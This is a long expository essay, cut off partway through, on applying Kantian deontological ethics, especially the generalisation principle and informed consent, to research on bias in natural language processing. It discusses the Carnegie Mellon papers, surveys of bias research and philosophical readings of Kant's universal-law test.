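# Deontological Ethics in NLP Research on Bias: The Generalisation Principle and Informed Consent

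## How Kantian principles came into research on bias in language technology

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building and studying computer systems that handle human language, such as translators, chatbots and filters for abusive posts. Since the mid-2010s, many NLP researchers have worked on bias, which is roughly the tendency of such systems to treat some groups of people worse than others. They have measured bias and tried to reduce it, but have seldom said which ethical theory makes it wrong. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to address this. Prabhumoye, Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Principled Frameworks for Evaluating Ethics in NLP Systems*, asked the field to choose an ethical framework before choosing its measurements. Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020) then applied two principles to four kinds of language system in *Case Study: Deontological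 Ethics in NLP*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021. The generalisation principle, which derives from the work of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, requires that your reasons for an act be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Respect for autonomy requires you to leave people the decisions that are their own, chiefly by obtaining their informed consent.

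Filters for abusive posts show why an ethical theory might help. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies from 2019 in which such filters scored tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than tweets without them. Part of the problem was how people had labelled the example tweets. When researchers alerted labellers to possible differences of dialect, they were significantly less likely to mark tweets with those features as offensive. *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Talat and Blodgett, 2025) says that, as a result, social media moderation systems disproportionately penalise posts in this dialect and may shut its speakers out of full participation online.

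Few people would defend such a filter, but they could object to it for different reasons: it makes mistakes, it loses some users their audience, it insults a dialect, and it treats the same remark differently depending on who wrote it. These objections lead to different standards for repairing the filter. Suppose that speakers of the dialect write two per cent of all posts. A filter that judges their posts badly and everyone else's well will still have an excellent overall score, so an engineer who objects only to mistakes could call it finished, while one who objects to unequal treatment could not.

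### Bias, stereotypes and harms

In statistics, "bias" is a neutral word for a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. Writers on computer ethics gave it a moral sense. In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, place this definition at the start of the modern discussion. Only the word "unfairly" makes the definition a moral one, and the definition doesn't specify what fairness requires. Ghosh and Wilson want to separate bias from harm. They argue that every body of text has some slant, which nobody can remove permanently, and that harm occurs when a slant hurts someone.

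A stereotype is a belief or association that ascribes traits to people because of the group they belong to. In a language system, it often takes the form of a statistical association. Many systems represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, computed so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. In one well-known set of embeddings, names associated with African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans were. This association came from the text used to compute the embeddings, not from a programmer.

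Researchers usually sort the resulting harms into two kinds. A system does representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, as when a text generator refers to transgender people by the wrong gender. It does allocative harm when it withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a job interview, from a group. The filter does both, because it marks a way of speaking as offensive and takes away the chance to be heard. Talat and Blodgett add harms of poor service, where a product works less well for some groups, and harms to people's state of mind. In one experiment they cite, Black participants used a voice assistant that made more errors for Black users than for white ones, and they reported more self-consciousness and lower self-esteem than the white participants did.

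The terms "representational harm" and "allocative harm" classify harms to people, but they are not enough to explain why a representational harm is wrong or how much allocative harm would justify a less accurate system.

### Wrong for its effects, or wrong in itself

Consequentialism and deontology are two large families of moral theory. According to consequentialism, only outcomes decide what is right. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, the right act is the one that brings about the greatest total welfare. According to deontology, acts are right or wrong depending on whether they conform to duties and rights, whatever their results. In the 2021 paper, Prabhumoye and colleagues illustrate the difference with racially biased hiring in universities. A deontologist might condemn it because it violates a human right to equal treatment regardless of race, while a consequentialist might condemn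 it because it narrows the range of minds in a department and so stifles academic creativity.

The consequentialist and the deontologist reach the same verdict, but they would give it up under different conditions. If someone showed that uniform departments were just as creative, the consequentialist would need a new argument, perhaps that rejected candidates lose income and standing, while the deontologist's argument would be unaffected. The deontologist, however, must explain where the right comes from and what counts as equal treatment. This is easy enough in the case of a prejudiced hiring committee but much harder in the case of the filter, which applies one rule to every post and still penalises one group. The paper describes the example as deliberately generic, and each family contains subtler theories.

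Kant's ethics is the most influential deontological theory. He derived all duties from one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, the version most of his sympathisers find attractive is the Formula of Humanity, which requires us never to treat people, including ourselves, merely as means, but always at the same time as ends in themselves. Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to direct one's own conduct by reason and to set one's own goals.

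Kant allowed people to use one another, as they do all the time, but not "merely" as means. The encyclopedia entry compares a taxi driver with a horse. A passenger may use either for transport, but must treat the driver in a way that the driver could, as a reasoning person, consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. The driver does not have to earn this respect, since on Kant's view even the most vicious people keep their claim to it. The formula thus contains two duties, to treat people as ends and never to use them merely as means. *Never Merely as a Means*, an article on consent in Kant's ethics, describes both as apparently without exception.

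The generalisation principle in the Carnegie Mellon papers corresponds to the universal-law version of the categorical imperative, and the papers take respect for autonomy from politics and medical ethics. Neither paper argues from the Formula of Humanity, but the formula helps to explain why the two principles belong together. Kant regarded all versions of the imperative as statements of the same law, though philosophers dispute in what sense, and in the taxi example, whether the passenger acts rightly already depends on the driver's consent.

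### From a list of harms to a missing theory

Medicine adopted rules for experiments on people after the Nuremberg trials, and review boards now approve or reject such experiments in advance. NLP had largely escaped that scrutiny. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) attribute this to the field's use of newswire and novels, which were already public and often old, and so kept researchers at a distance from any living author. That distance ended when researchers began using social media. Yet when Hovy and Spruit searched the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic", they found three items: a panel discussion, a book review, and one that dealt mostly with legal questions and the quality of datasets.

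Hovy and Spruit offered the field terms for these problems. Exclusion occurs when a system works worse for people whose language is underrepresented in its training data. Overgeneralisation occurs when a system guesses at someone's gender, age or religion and its users rely on the guess. Overexposure and underexposure come from researchers' choice of topics. Repeated findings that one group's language is hard to process can make the group itself seem abnormal, while neglected languages go without tools. Dual use means that others can use a technique for harmful purposes. For example, analysing writing style can help trace the origin of historic texts, but it also threatens the anonymity of political dissidents. For overgeneralisation, Hovy and Spruit proposed asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. Answering this means weighing outcomes, though they did not label it that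 way. They hoped that ethics, the field one of them worked in, could contribute a more general framework, but their paper does not choose an ethical theory.

The French researchers Lefeuvre, Antoine and Allegre (2015) had already compared consequentialist and deontological ethics in *Ethique conséquentialiste et traitement automatique des langues*. They chose consequentialism because they thought it was the better way to raise awareness in a field that had barely begun to examine its own practices. They used a method from industrial risk analysis, which involves identifying what might cause damage, who or what would suffer it, and how serious and probable it is. They sorted the risks of language technology into three classes for individuals (physical, cognitive and psychological) and two for society (people's relations to it, and the social system itself). In their examples, a voice-controlled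 wheelchair misinterprets a command and hits a wall, and warehouse workers who take spoken orders from a machine work faster and hurt their backs. A follow-up article, *Typologie de facteurs de risque* (2016), sets aside a third tradition, virtue ethics, because it depends on a person's character and intentions, which the technologies in question don't have. Deontologists face a similar difficulty because the generalisation principle also applies to reasons, so they have to specify whose reasons they are judging.

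Three years later, Fort and Amblard (2018), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues*, a talk given in Nancy, described the ethics of NLP as often consequentialist and asked what a deontological view would add. They answered by mapping the people who produce language data, sometimes unknowingly, and the researchers, companies and governments that use it. They also showed Google's terms of use and asked whether consent of that kind is really informed. Such work has stayed rare. Fort (2026), in *Ethics in AI (NLP, in particular)*, a set of lecture slides, lists only three systemic approaches to the ethics of the field, including these two French works.

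In a four-page paper for a 2019 workshop in Florence, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made the bluntest demand for an ethical theory. NLP researchers, they wrote, "are evaluating ourselves, on metrics of our own choosing". The field was asking whether systems do the right thing without first asking how to decide what "right" means. They proposed taking an answer from philosophy, because it would be older than the systems being judged and independent of their makers. They described two candidates, the generalisation principle and the utilitarian principle, and declined to say which is correct.

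They predicted that researchers who adopted the generalisation principle would favour transparent systems that use only the information a task requires, and would soon achieve more equal accuracy across groups. Utilitarians, they thought, would build large test sets that mirror real use, judge systems by overall accuracy, and come to neglect measures of equality between groups. The second prediction is hasty, because overall accuracy stands in for welfare only if every error does equal harm. A utilitarian who thought that wrongly deleting a post does more harm when the speaker is already marginalised would have reason to count errors by group.

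### The survey of 146 papers

Blodgett and colleagues supplied the evidence that something was missing from this research. They gathered all 146 papers on bias in NLP that they could find up to May 2020, excluding work on speech. For each paper, they recorded the harms it gave as its motivation and the harms its method measured or reduced. A paper could fall under several headings, so the counts do not add up to 146.

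| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with features of a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

Most strikingly, the first row shows that thirty papers invoked harms such as lost jobs or loans, but only four tried to measure or reduce them. Many authors justified work on embeddings by pointing to a later harm, typically a biased filter for job applications, and never checked whether it occurred. Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32 per cent of the papers had no apparent ethical motivation and often addressed only performance. Authors used "racial bias" for associations between names and unpleasant words, for uneven sentiment scores and for the treatment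 of dialect speakers' tweets, as if these were one problem, although some concern the people a text mentions and others concern the people who wrote it.

The survey recommended that researchers state why a system's behaviour is harmful, how and to whom, and be open about the moral reasoning behind their answer. It did not recommend a moral theory, but directed readers to sociolinguistics and social psychology, the communities that the systems affect, and the question of who holds power over whom.

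Most researchers have not followed the advice. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias from four leading venues over ten years and found that 155 (82 per cent) gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one. More than half of those 155 appeared after the 2020 survey. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a smaller review of 20 papers, found that a quarter did not define bias concretely and only 45 per cent gave clear ethical reasons for their choices. In *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, Gautam (2025) criticises researchers for also using "stereotypes" and several other popular terms without defining them, and designed a university seminar to teach students to avoid this.

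This vagueness causes practical problems. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests for occupational gender bias on ten large language models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The tests still disagreed when the researchers tried six weaker models, which differ more from one another. They conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The direction of the bias also varied. Tests that forced the models to choose, for instance between equally good job candidates, mostly showed a tilt towards women, while the same models' free writing followed the old stereotypes. Whether a tilt towards women is another bias or a fair correction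 is a moral question that better tests alone will not answer.

### What the 2021 paper set out to do

In their 2021 paper, Prabhumoye and colleagues start from the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, which they read as evidence of a gap between NLP and moral philosophy. That interpretation is their own, since Blodgett and colleagues mainly criticised the neglect of work in the social sciences. Prabhumoye and colleagues wanted to show researchers with no philosophical training how to apply an ethical theory to real systems. They write that an ethical principle can help researchers choose which problems deserve attention and how to solve them, and they concentrate on the choice of problems.

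"Case Study: Deontological Ethics in NLP" gives three reasons for choosing deontology. The first is that the theory is convincing in its own right, because it sets firm duties and rights that protect the value of every person. The second is that its rules apply universally, so a researcher can follow them without tracing all the consequences of each action, which simple forms of utilitarianism require. The third is that duties that bind everyone equally fit the legal idea of the rule of law.

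The first reason is a statement of conviction and will persuade only readers who share it. The second is the most useful to an engineer, but it overstates what the generalisation principle can do. Applying the principle means judging an act together with the reasons for it, and those reasons differ from case to case. There are also doubts about whether any rules hold across all cultures. The authors reply briefly that the work of bodies such as the United Nations presupposes that rules can. The third reason shows that deontology suits institutions that already work by general rules, though a consequentialist can also value the rule of law for the good it does.

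Two of the four case studies apply the generalisation principle to systems that answer questions without being able to explain their answers and to systems that flag objectionable content. The other two apply respect for autonomy to machine translation and to voice assistants that talk with children. The authors present the work as the first of its kind to show why and how ethical frameworks should guide the evaluation of NLP systems. The two French works had already used a consequentialist framework and a deontological view, so the new parts are the case studies and the two explicit principles.

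The 2021 paper states that bias falls within the scope of its principles but does not address it specifically, because the topic has already received a great deal of attention. Readers must therefore assemble a deontological account of bias from several sources. The 2019 paper applies the generalisation principle directly to systems whose predictions depend on a person's gender or dialect. The 2021 paper's case study on objectionable content deals with stereotypes and with subtle slights that filters miss, and its case study on translation cites a finding that commercial translation systems make their users sound older and more male than they are. The rest comes from later work by other researchers.

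## What the generalisation principle says and when an action fails it

The generalisation principle comes from Kant's Formula of Universal Law, under which you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is an act together with the reasons for doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full maxim includes the act, the circumstances in which you will do it, and the end you hope to achieve. For example, "I will borrow money" becomes a maxim only once you add circumstances and an end, as in "When I am short of money, I will borrow some on a false promise to repay it, in order to get cash easily."

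Kant's own example is a false promise. A man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan, though he knows he never can. To test his maxim, he imagines a world in which everyone in need does the same. Lenders in that world would not believe such promises, so nobody could get money by making them. The man cannot consistently will both his own false promise and a world in which false promises bring in no money, so Kant concludes that he must not make it.

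The man's lie works only because most people's promises are honest, so he relies on their honesty while exempting himself from it. This objection holds even if his lie leads to no others and does no measurable damage to anyone's trust.

### Conceiving a world and willing it

A maxim can fail Kant's test in two ways. Sometimes you cannot coherently conceive of a world in which everyone acts on it, which philosophers call a contradiction in conception. The standard example is the false promise. Sometimes you can conceive of such a world but cannot rationally will it, which they call a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone in need. A world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, but people cannot foresee everything they will need to achieve their aims, and sometimes they will need help from others. A rational person who wills an end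 also wills the means to it, so this man cannot rationally will a world in which no one would help him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links each kind of failure to a different kind of duty. A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, such as the duty never to make a false promise, which allows no exceptions to suit your inclinations. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, which requires you to adopt an end and pursue it sometimes and to some extent. For example, you must help others, but you have some choice about whom, when and how much.

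In either case, the contradiction arises only when you combine the maxim with its universal version. A plan to lie for money, for example, can be carried out and often is, unlike a plan to find a married bachelor. Philosophers disagree about exactly where the contradiction lies.

### What kind of contradiction

Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguished three readings, each with some support in Kant's texts. On the logical reading, universal false promising would abolish the practice of promising, so someone making a false promise would be imagining a world in which he makes a promise and there are no promises. This reading works for acts that belong to a practice, because abuse can destroy a practice, but not for killing, which depends only on the laws of nature. Korsgaard imagines parents who kill children that cry at night more than average, to get enough sleep.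 A world in which all such parents did this would be horrible, but you can conceive of it without contradiction.

On the teleological reading, an action fails the principle if universalising its maxim would frustrate a natural purpose. Promising serves to create trust, and it would do this badly if everyone lied. Kant argues similarly that self-love serves to preserve life, so a law of suicide from self-love would turn the instinct against its own function. Korsgaard objects that the agent need not care about that function. Someone who wants to die has no use for an instinct of self-preservation and can happily will that it disappear.

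Korsgaard defends the practical reading, which concerns only the agent's own purpose. A maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve that purpose once it became the standard way of pursuing it. The man proposes to get money with a promise, while willing a world in which promises of that kind get nobody any money. Korsgaard takes this idea of contradiction from Kant's account of means and ends. To will an end, rather than merely wish for it, is to see yourself as the cause that will bring it about, which already includes using the available means. Someone who wills the end while willing that the means be useless therefore contradicts himself.

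The practical reading also answers two old objections. Hegel argued that a world without property or deposits contains no contradiction, so Kant must have assumed that such institutions ought to exist. Korsgaard replies that the cheat is the one who assumes this, since he plans to use the institution to get what he wants. John Stuart Mill argued that Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone behaving immorally. On the practical reading, the test is whether the act would still achieve the agent's purpose in a world where everyone did it, not whether that world would be a bad one.

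Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that all these readings neglect the words "at the same time" in the formula. On the practical reading, the contradiction lies within the world where everyone acts on the maxim, but Kleingeld places it between willing the maxim as your own and willing it as a law for everyone. For example, you would contradict yourself by willing both that you eat chocolate and that nobody eats chocolate. Likewise, the false promiser wills both that he obtain money by a false promise and that nobody do so. This "volitional" reading needs no special sense of contradiction, because the agent wills something and its opposite.

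Several critics replied that this extra contradiction is unnecessary, because a maxim that nobody can conceive as a universal law has already failed. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, compares such a maxim to a learner driver who cannot start the car. The examiner can stop there, but the learner has failed the driving test, not a separate test of starting engines. The dispute does not change the verdict on false promises, but it matters for violence, where the practical and volitional readings differ.

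### Hooker's principle and the stolen watch

The Carnegie Mellon papers on NLP use the name "generalisation principle", which John Hooker, at the same university, also uses for his version of Kant's test. Kant asked what you can will, but Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, asks whether you can rationally believe that your reasons are consistent with everyone acting on them. He calls the reasons and the act together an "action plan", to avoid Kant's unfamiliar word "maxim".

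Hooker's argument starts from the universality of reason: whether reasons justify an act does not depend on who has them. Similarly, evidence that justifies a classifier's prediction about one person would justify the same prediction about anyone. If convenience justifies my lie, for example, it also justifies everyone else's. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient to deceive, nobody would believe the lies, so my lie would deceive nobody and I would have no reason to tell it. Hooker also concludes that unethical behaviour is not really action, because incoherent reasons cannot explain why anyone did anything. This conclusion is hard to accept, since we often explain thefts by the thief's reasons, but the generalisation principle does not depend on it.

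Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, wrote the principle in modal logic, the logic of what is possible or necessary. They wanted to give machines ethical principles without deriving what ought to be from what people happen to do. An action plan is generalisable, they say, if and only if this formula is true:

◇ₐ P( ∀x( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

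| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the agent whose plan you are testing |
| x | any agent |
| C(x) | the reasons apply to x |
| A(x) | x performs the act |
| C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) | x regards the reasons as justifying the act |
| ∀x | for every agent x |
| ∧ | and |
| P(…) | it is physically possible that … |
| ◇ₐ … | a can rationally believe that … |

The formula means that the agent can rationally believe it possible for everyone to have the same plan while the agent's reasons still apply and the agent still acts on them. The arrow means only that someone considers the reasons good enough; it does not mean logical implication. So the formula strictly describes a case in which everyone *accepts* the plan, and Kim and colleagues assume that people who accept it also carry it out.

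In the paper's example, I steal a watch on open display in a shop because I would like a new one and can get away with taking it. A is the theft, and C has two parts: C₁, the agent would like to possess an item on display, and C₂, the agent can get away with stealing it. If everyone stole whenever C₁ and C₂ held, shops would protect their goods and I could no longer get away with it. I cannot rationally believe both that everyone acts on my plan and that C₂ is still true of me, so the formula is false and the plan fails the principle.

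The last two parts of the formula, C(a) and A(a), require that the thief's own reasons still apply and that the theft takes place. Without them, the plan "steal when you can get away with it" would pass, because the thief could point to a world in which every shop is impossible to rob. Everyone there could hold the plan without anyone being able to steal.

The letter P is less satisfactory. No law of physics forces a shopkeeper to install an alarm, so a world of universal theft and careless shopkeepers is physically possible, and the formula, taken literally, might permit the theft. Kim and colleagues evidently mean something closer to "possible given how people behave", because they suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. In a later position paper in the proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), Hooker drops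 the word "physically" and asks what it is rational to believe "given available evidence", which fits the shop example better.

Hooker and his colleagues' version of the test also depends on facts about society. Kleingeld thinks Kant intended a stricter test, which considers only what follows necessarily and immediately from a maxim's becoming a universal law. On that view, the false promise fails at once because everyone would know that such promises were false, so it doesn't matter how long trust would take to decay. Hooker and his colleagues instead take the condition from ethics and use observation to check whether the world meets it. An engineer may find this more useful, since surveys and experiments can then inform the verdict. The drawback is that the verdict can change with the facts, so this theft would pass in a society where shopkeepers didn't mind losing their stock.

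A second example shows that the reasons for an act matter as much as the act itself. An ambulance driver plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would make a journey faster. If all ambulance drivers did this, even when there was no emergency, other drivers would learn to ignore the siren and lights. The plan fails because they would then no longer save time. A plan to use them only in emergencies would presumably pass, since other drivers would still respond to them.

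### The version for NLP researchers

Prabhumoye and colleagues state their own version of the principle, citing the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Kant. They call an action A, taken for reasons R, ethical "if and only if" one can conceive of a "world where all people perform A for reasons R". In a negative version that they consider clearer, the action is unethical if and only if such a world "logically contradicts R".

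Plagiarism is an example of an action that fails the generalisation principle. Consider a researcher, G, who plans to submit a plagiarised paper to a leading conference for three reasons. First, G expects to get away with it, because the conference trusts its authors and does not use detection software. Second, the paper would add 100 citations to G's profile. Third, the citations would improve G's chances of getting a job. If every researcher who wanted a better profile did the same, every profile would gain 100 citations, the extra citations would lose their value, and G's chances of getting a job would not improve. This contradicts G's third reason, so the plagiarism is unethical under the principle.

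Despite the word "logically", this is a practical contradiction. We can easily conceive of a world in which all ambitious researchers plagiarise, but their plagiarism wouldn't get them what they want. A defender of the logical reading might answer that copying requires originals, so if everyone copied, there would soon be nothing new to copy. But the paper makes a different argument, and plagiarists could copy from the existing literature for a long time.

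As it stands, the argument would also rule out honest competition, because citation inflation alone does not distinguish it from cheating. Suppose that every researcher who wants a job writes an honest paper that earns 100 citations. All profiles again rise together, 100 citations lose their value, and the honest author's reason fails in the same way. It is also unclear whether G's reason fails. If everyone else plagiarised, a researcher who abstained would be 100 citations behind them, so plagiarising would still improve G's chances.

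G's expectation of getting away with it provides a better contradiction. A conference flooded with copied papers would begin to check for them, just as the shop would protect its watches. Korsgaard's discussion of cheating in entrance examinations suggests another. If everyone cheated, many incompetent candidates would get in, and the institution would find some other way to select students. Employers likewise count citations as some evidence of good research. If everyone plagiarised, citations would no longer be evidence of this, and employers would stop relying on them. Universal honest work would not have this effect, so this version of the argument rules out G but not the honest rival.

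The words "if and only if" are a more serious problem, because they imply that any action that passes the test is ethical. Kim and colleagues claim only that an ethical plan must pass. They add two further requirements, maximising expected utility and respecting other agents' autonomy, and allow that even all three together may not be enough. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which uses the same example of the stolen watch, also says "only if". Prabhumoye and colleagues don't seem to want the stronger claim. They write in a footnote that Kant would think the principle could settle every ethical decision but that they do not. Half of their case studies also rest on respect for autonomy, which would be an unnecessary requirement if passing the generalisation principle were enough to make an action ethical.

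Prabhumoye and colleagues' positive and negative statements also disagree. The positive statement requires only that we can conceive of a world in which everyone acts as the agent does, while the negative one requires that this world not contradict the agent's reasons. Universal plagiarism is conceivable but contradicts G's reason about the job, so G acts ethically by the positive statement and unethically by the negative one. One might save the positive statement by requiring that R remain true in the imagined world. We would then have to conceive of a world in which everyone plagiarises and thereby improves their prospects, which we cannot do. Kim and colleagues make this requirement explicit with C(a). Without it, we can imagine people who all plagiarise for a mistaken reason. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge "considerable leeway" in what a conceivable world means. It is safest to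 follow their negative statement, read in Hooker's way, since their plagiarism argument does so too.

The NLP version leaves out contradiction in the will. Suppose a company ignores speakers of a small dialect because serving them would be unprofitable. If every company did the same, these speakers would have no language technology, but such a world is conceivable and serving them would still be unprofitable in it, so the company satisfies both statements of the principle. Kant's test also requires that the company's managers could rationally will that nobody help others when helping is unprofitable, given that they may need such help themselves. Kim and colleagues also leave out contradiction in the will, but their separate requirement to maximise utility rules out some of the same actions, while the NLP version has nothing comparable.

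### Reasons made to measure

Under every version of the principle, whether an act passes depends on how the reasons for it are described, and a clever agent can choose the description. Suppose the thief says he is stealing a watch from a shop with a green door on the last Tuesday in March. If everyone with those reasons did the same, there would be few thefts, no shop would change its locks, and his plan would pass.

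Kim and colleagues reply that the plan must contain the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the act, so their formula refers to an item in a shop and not to a watch. To find these conditions, we can ask what would change the thief's mind. If he would steal just as readily on a Wednesday, the day is not one of his reasons. Korsgaard makes a related demand when she rejects as incomplete a maxim of killing any baby that weighs less than six pounds, because the weight by itself is not recognisable as a reason for killing.

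This reply works against sham descriptions, but some people really do have narrow reasons. Kim and colleagues mention that a thief may also care that the shop can easily bear the loss, that no employee will suffer for it, and that he won't feel guilty afterwards, but they set these conditions aside to keep the example simple. Thieves who would steal only under all these conditions might be so few that shops would never respond. Such a thief would then pass the test without misstating his reasons, yet his theft still looks wrong. Hooker could say that sensitivity to context is a virtue of the principle. In his 2024 position paper, he argues that the principle needs no special treatment of exceptions, because it assesses an act together with its rationale. This gives the right result for an ambulance in an emergency, but the principle alone gives no reason to excuse the ambulance and not the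 thief.

The opposite difficulty is that a plan can pass the test because it is so general, and the demand for generality makes this worse. An opportunist might truthfully say that his reason has nothing to do with shops, and that he does whatever benefits him, by any method that still works. If everyone followed this plan, some methods would stop working, and he would move on to others. Kant's full test can rule this plan out. Kleingeld discusses the maxim of giving one's own interests unlimited priority over everyone else's. A world in which everyone acts on this maxim is conceivable, but if you will that world, you will that others put their interests above yours, while in acting on the maxim you will that yours come first. This is a contradiction in the will, a part of Kant's test that the NLP version omits. A researcher who follows the advice to state the most general reasons may therefore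 arrive at the kind of plan that the shortened test cannot catch.

It is right to demand an agent's real reasons, but outsiders may have no way of checking whether an organisation has given them. A company can announce one reason for releasing a system and act on another, and its managers may have different reasons.

### Harmless acts that fail

Other critics say that the test is too strict. The nineteenth-century philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that it would forbid helping the poor, because if everyone helped them, there would be no poor people left to help and no one could carry out the duty. Korsgaard answers that there is no practical contradiction, because the purpose of helping is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty fulfils this purpose better than any single gift could. The answer is convincing, and it also shows why the test must ask about the agent's purpose. On a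 purely logical reading, the reply to Bradley has to be that people in such a world still hold a policy of helping those in need, even though no one needs help.

Becoming a doctor to earn a living is a harder case. If everyone did it, there would be no farmers or builders, and most of the doctors would have no income. Korsgaard replies that an aspiring doctor wants a profession with certain features, such as secure and useful work, and medicine is only one example. The more of these features we specify, the closer we come to the reasons the test should examine. Everyone could choose a profession for such reasons, since different people would end up in different ones.

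The same reply works for many everyday acts that depend on others doing something else. A commuter takes a back road because it is empty. If every commuter took it for that reason, it would not be empty. But the commuter's more general reason is to take whichever road is quicker, and everyone can act on that, because traffic would spread over both roads until neither was quicker. Stating the reason more generally lets this innocent plan pass the test, but it also let the opportunist's guilty plan pass.

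Kleingeld argues that competition is not a counterexample either, even though players try to win and cannot all succeed. A player pursues victory only within the rules and with the opponents' consent, so you can will that all players try to win. Many games would be impossible if they didn't. This argument depends heavily on consent and fair rules, and Kleingeld accepts that the rules themselves must be justifiable. In the job market, the principle can therefore rule out plagiarism without ruling out ambition, but it does not settle whether citations are a fair way to choose between candidates.

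These replies deal with the usual examples fairly well, but they share a weakness. The defender already knows the act is innocent and keeps looking for a description under which it passes. A researcher who applies the principle to an unfamiliar system doesn't have that knowledge to guide her. If her plan fails, she should at least ask whether it fails under every honest description of her reasons before she concludes that it is wrong.

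### Wrongful acts that pass

Violence is the most difficult case for the practical reading, which rules out conduct that works only because it is exceptional, such as cheating and free-riding. Many violent acts would work just as well if everyone committed them. Korsgaard can still rule out some of them. Suppose you are second in line for a job and consider murdering the candidate ahead of you. If murder were the standard way to get a job, you would become a target as soon as you had one. Wanting something includes wanting to possess it securely, so universal murder would defeat your purpose.

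*Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* contains a similar argument about the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Someone who kills "harmful" people to make everyone happier would fail at this if others did the same, because everyone would fear being judged harmful. But the result can depend on how we describe the purpose. Kleingeld considers a maxim of killing a few people, without their consent, whenever this would save a larger number. If surgeons everywhere secretly killed passers-by for their organs, people might well live in fear, but by assumption more people would live. The maxim's purpose is to save lives, and universal practice promotes that purpose, so the maxim passes on the practical reading.

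Killing from hatred or for revenge passes the test too, as Korsgaard admits. The killer wants the victim dead and gets what he wants whether or not others do the same. Adding that he also wants to survive doesn't help, because that is a separate wish, and a killer who was ready to die would still pass. Korsgaard replies that Kant designed the test for the temptation to make oneself an exception, which is the kind of wrongdoing that tempts most people in everyday life. She adds that the Formula of Humanity condemns these killings without difficulty. With this reply she defends Kant's ethics as a whole but concedes that the practical reading of universal law is incomplete.

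Kleingeld's volitional reading goes further by finding a contradiction between two acts of will. Willing a universal law of killing from hatred means willing that others kill you whenever they hate you, which would end your ability to pursue anything. But a rational being also necessarily wills the means to its present and future ends, including staying alive. This argument is persuasive for hatred and revenge but less so for the surgeons, because a consequentialist could answer that a policy that saves more lives gives each of us a better chance of surviving to pursue our ends.

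A further difficulty is that this is a contradiction in the will, which usually yields only an imperfect duty, one that leaves room for choice. Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar, asked whether we may then sometimes kill for convenience, just as we may sometimes decline to help. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, replies that this comparison overlooks the difference between declining to help on a particular occasion and having a policy of never helping. Someone committed to helping others may sometimes decline, but someone who declines because of such a policy acts on a forbidden maxim and does wrong every time. Killing for convenience also means acting on a forbidden maxim, so it is never permissible. If this is right, contradiction in the will can support strict prohibitions, and omitting it weakens the NLP version even more.

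Some wrongful acts pass the generalisation principle, and how much this matters depends on whether passing is meant to be enough to make an act ethical. For Kim and colleagues, an act that passes has met one requirement but may still violate another, and they treat murder as an extreme violation of autonomy. Under the NLP version, an act is ethical "if and only if" it passes. Taken literally, this implies that someone who kills from hatred acts ethically, which is reason enough to reject the stronger wording.

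Discrimination can have the same structure as killing from hatred. An employer who turns away applicants from one ethnic group because he dislikes them does not depend on other employers' restraint. If they all did the same, he would achieve his purpose more fully, since he would have even less contact with the people he dislikes. There is no contradiction here under Hooker's formula or the practical reading. There may be one under the volitional reading, since the employer would have to will that others shut him out of work whenever they disliked his own group. The case is different if he rejects a group because he believes its members do worse work. His reason is then a claim about evidence, and the generalisation principle can be applied by asking whether he would accept the same kind of evidence about anyone else.

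## Biased predictions under the generalisation principle

A classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, can also come to use group membership as evidence without anyone intending it. In their 2019 paper, Prabhumoye and colleagues turned the generalisation principle into a rule for such programs, with two requirements. The consistency requirement is that a classifier must make the same decision whenever it receives the same evidence. The relevance requirement is that it must not use evidence irrelevant to its task.

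### From Kant to a rule for classifiers

The argument for the rule takes up only a few sentences and leaves some steps unstated. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If reasons justify an act, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply.
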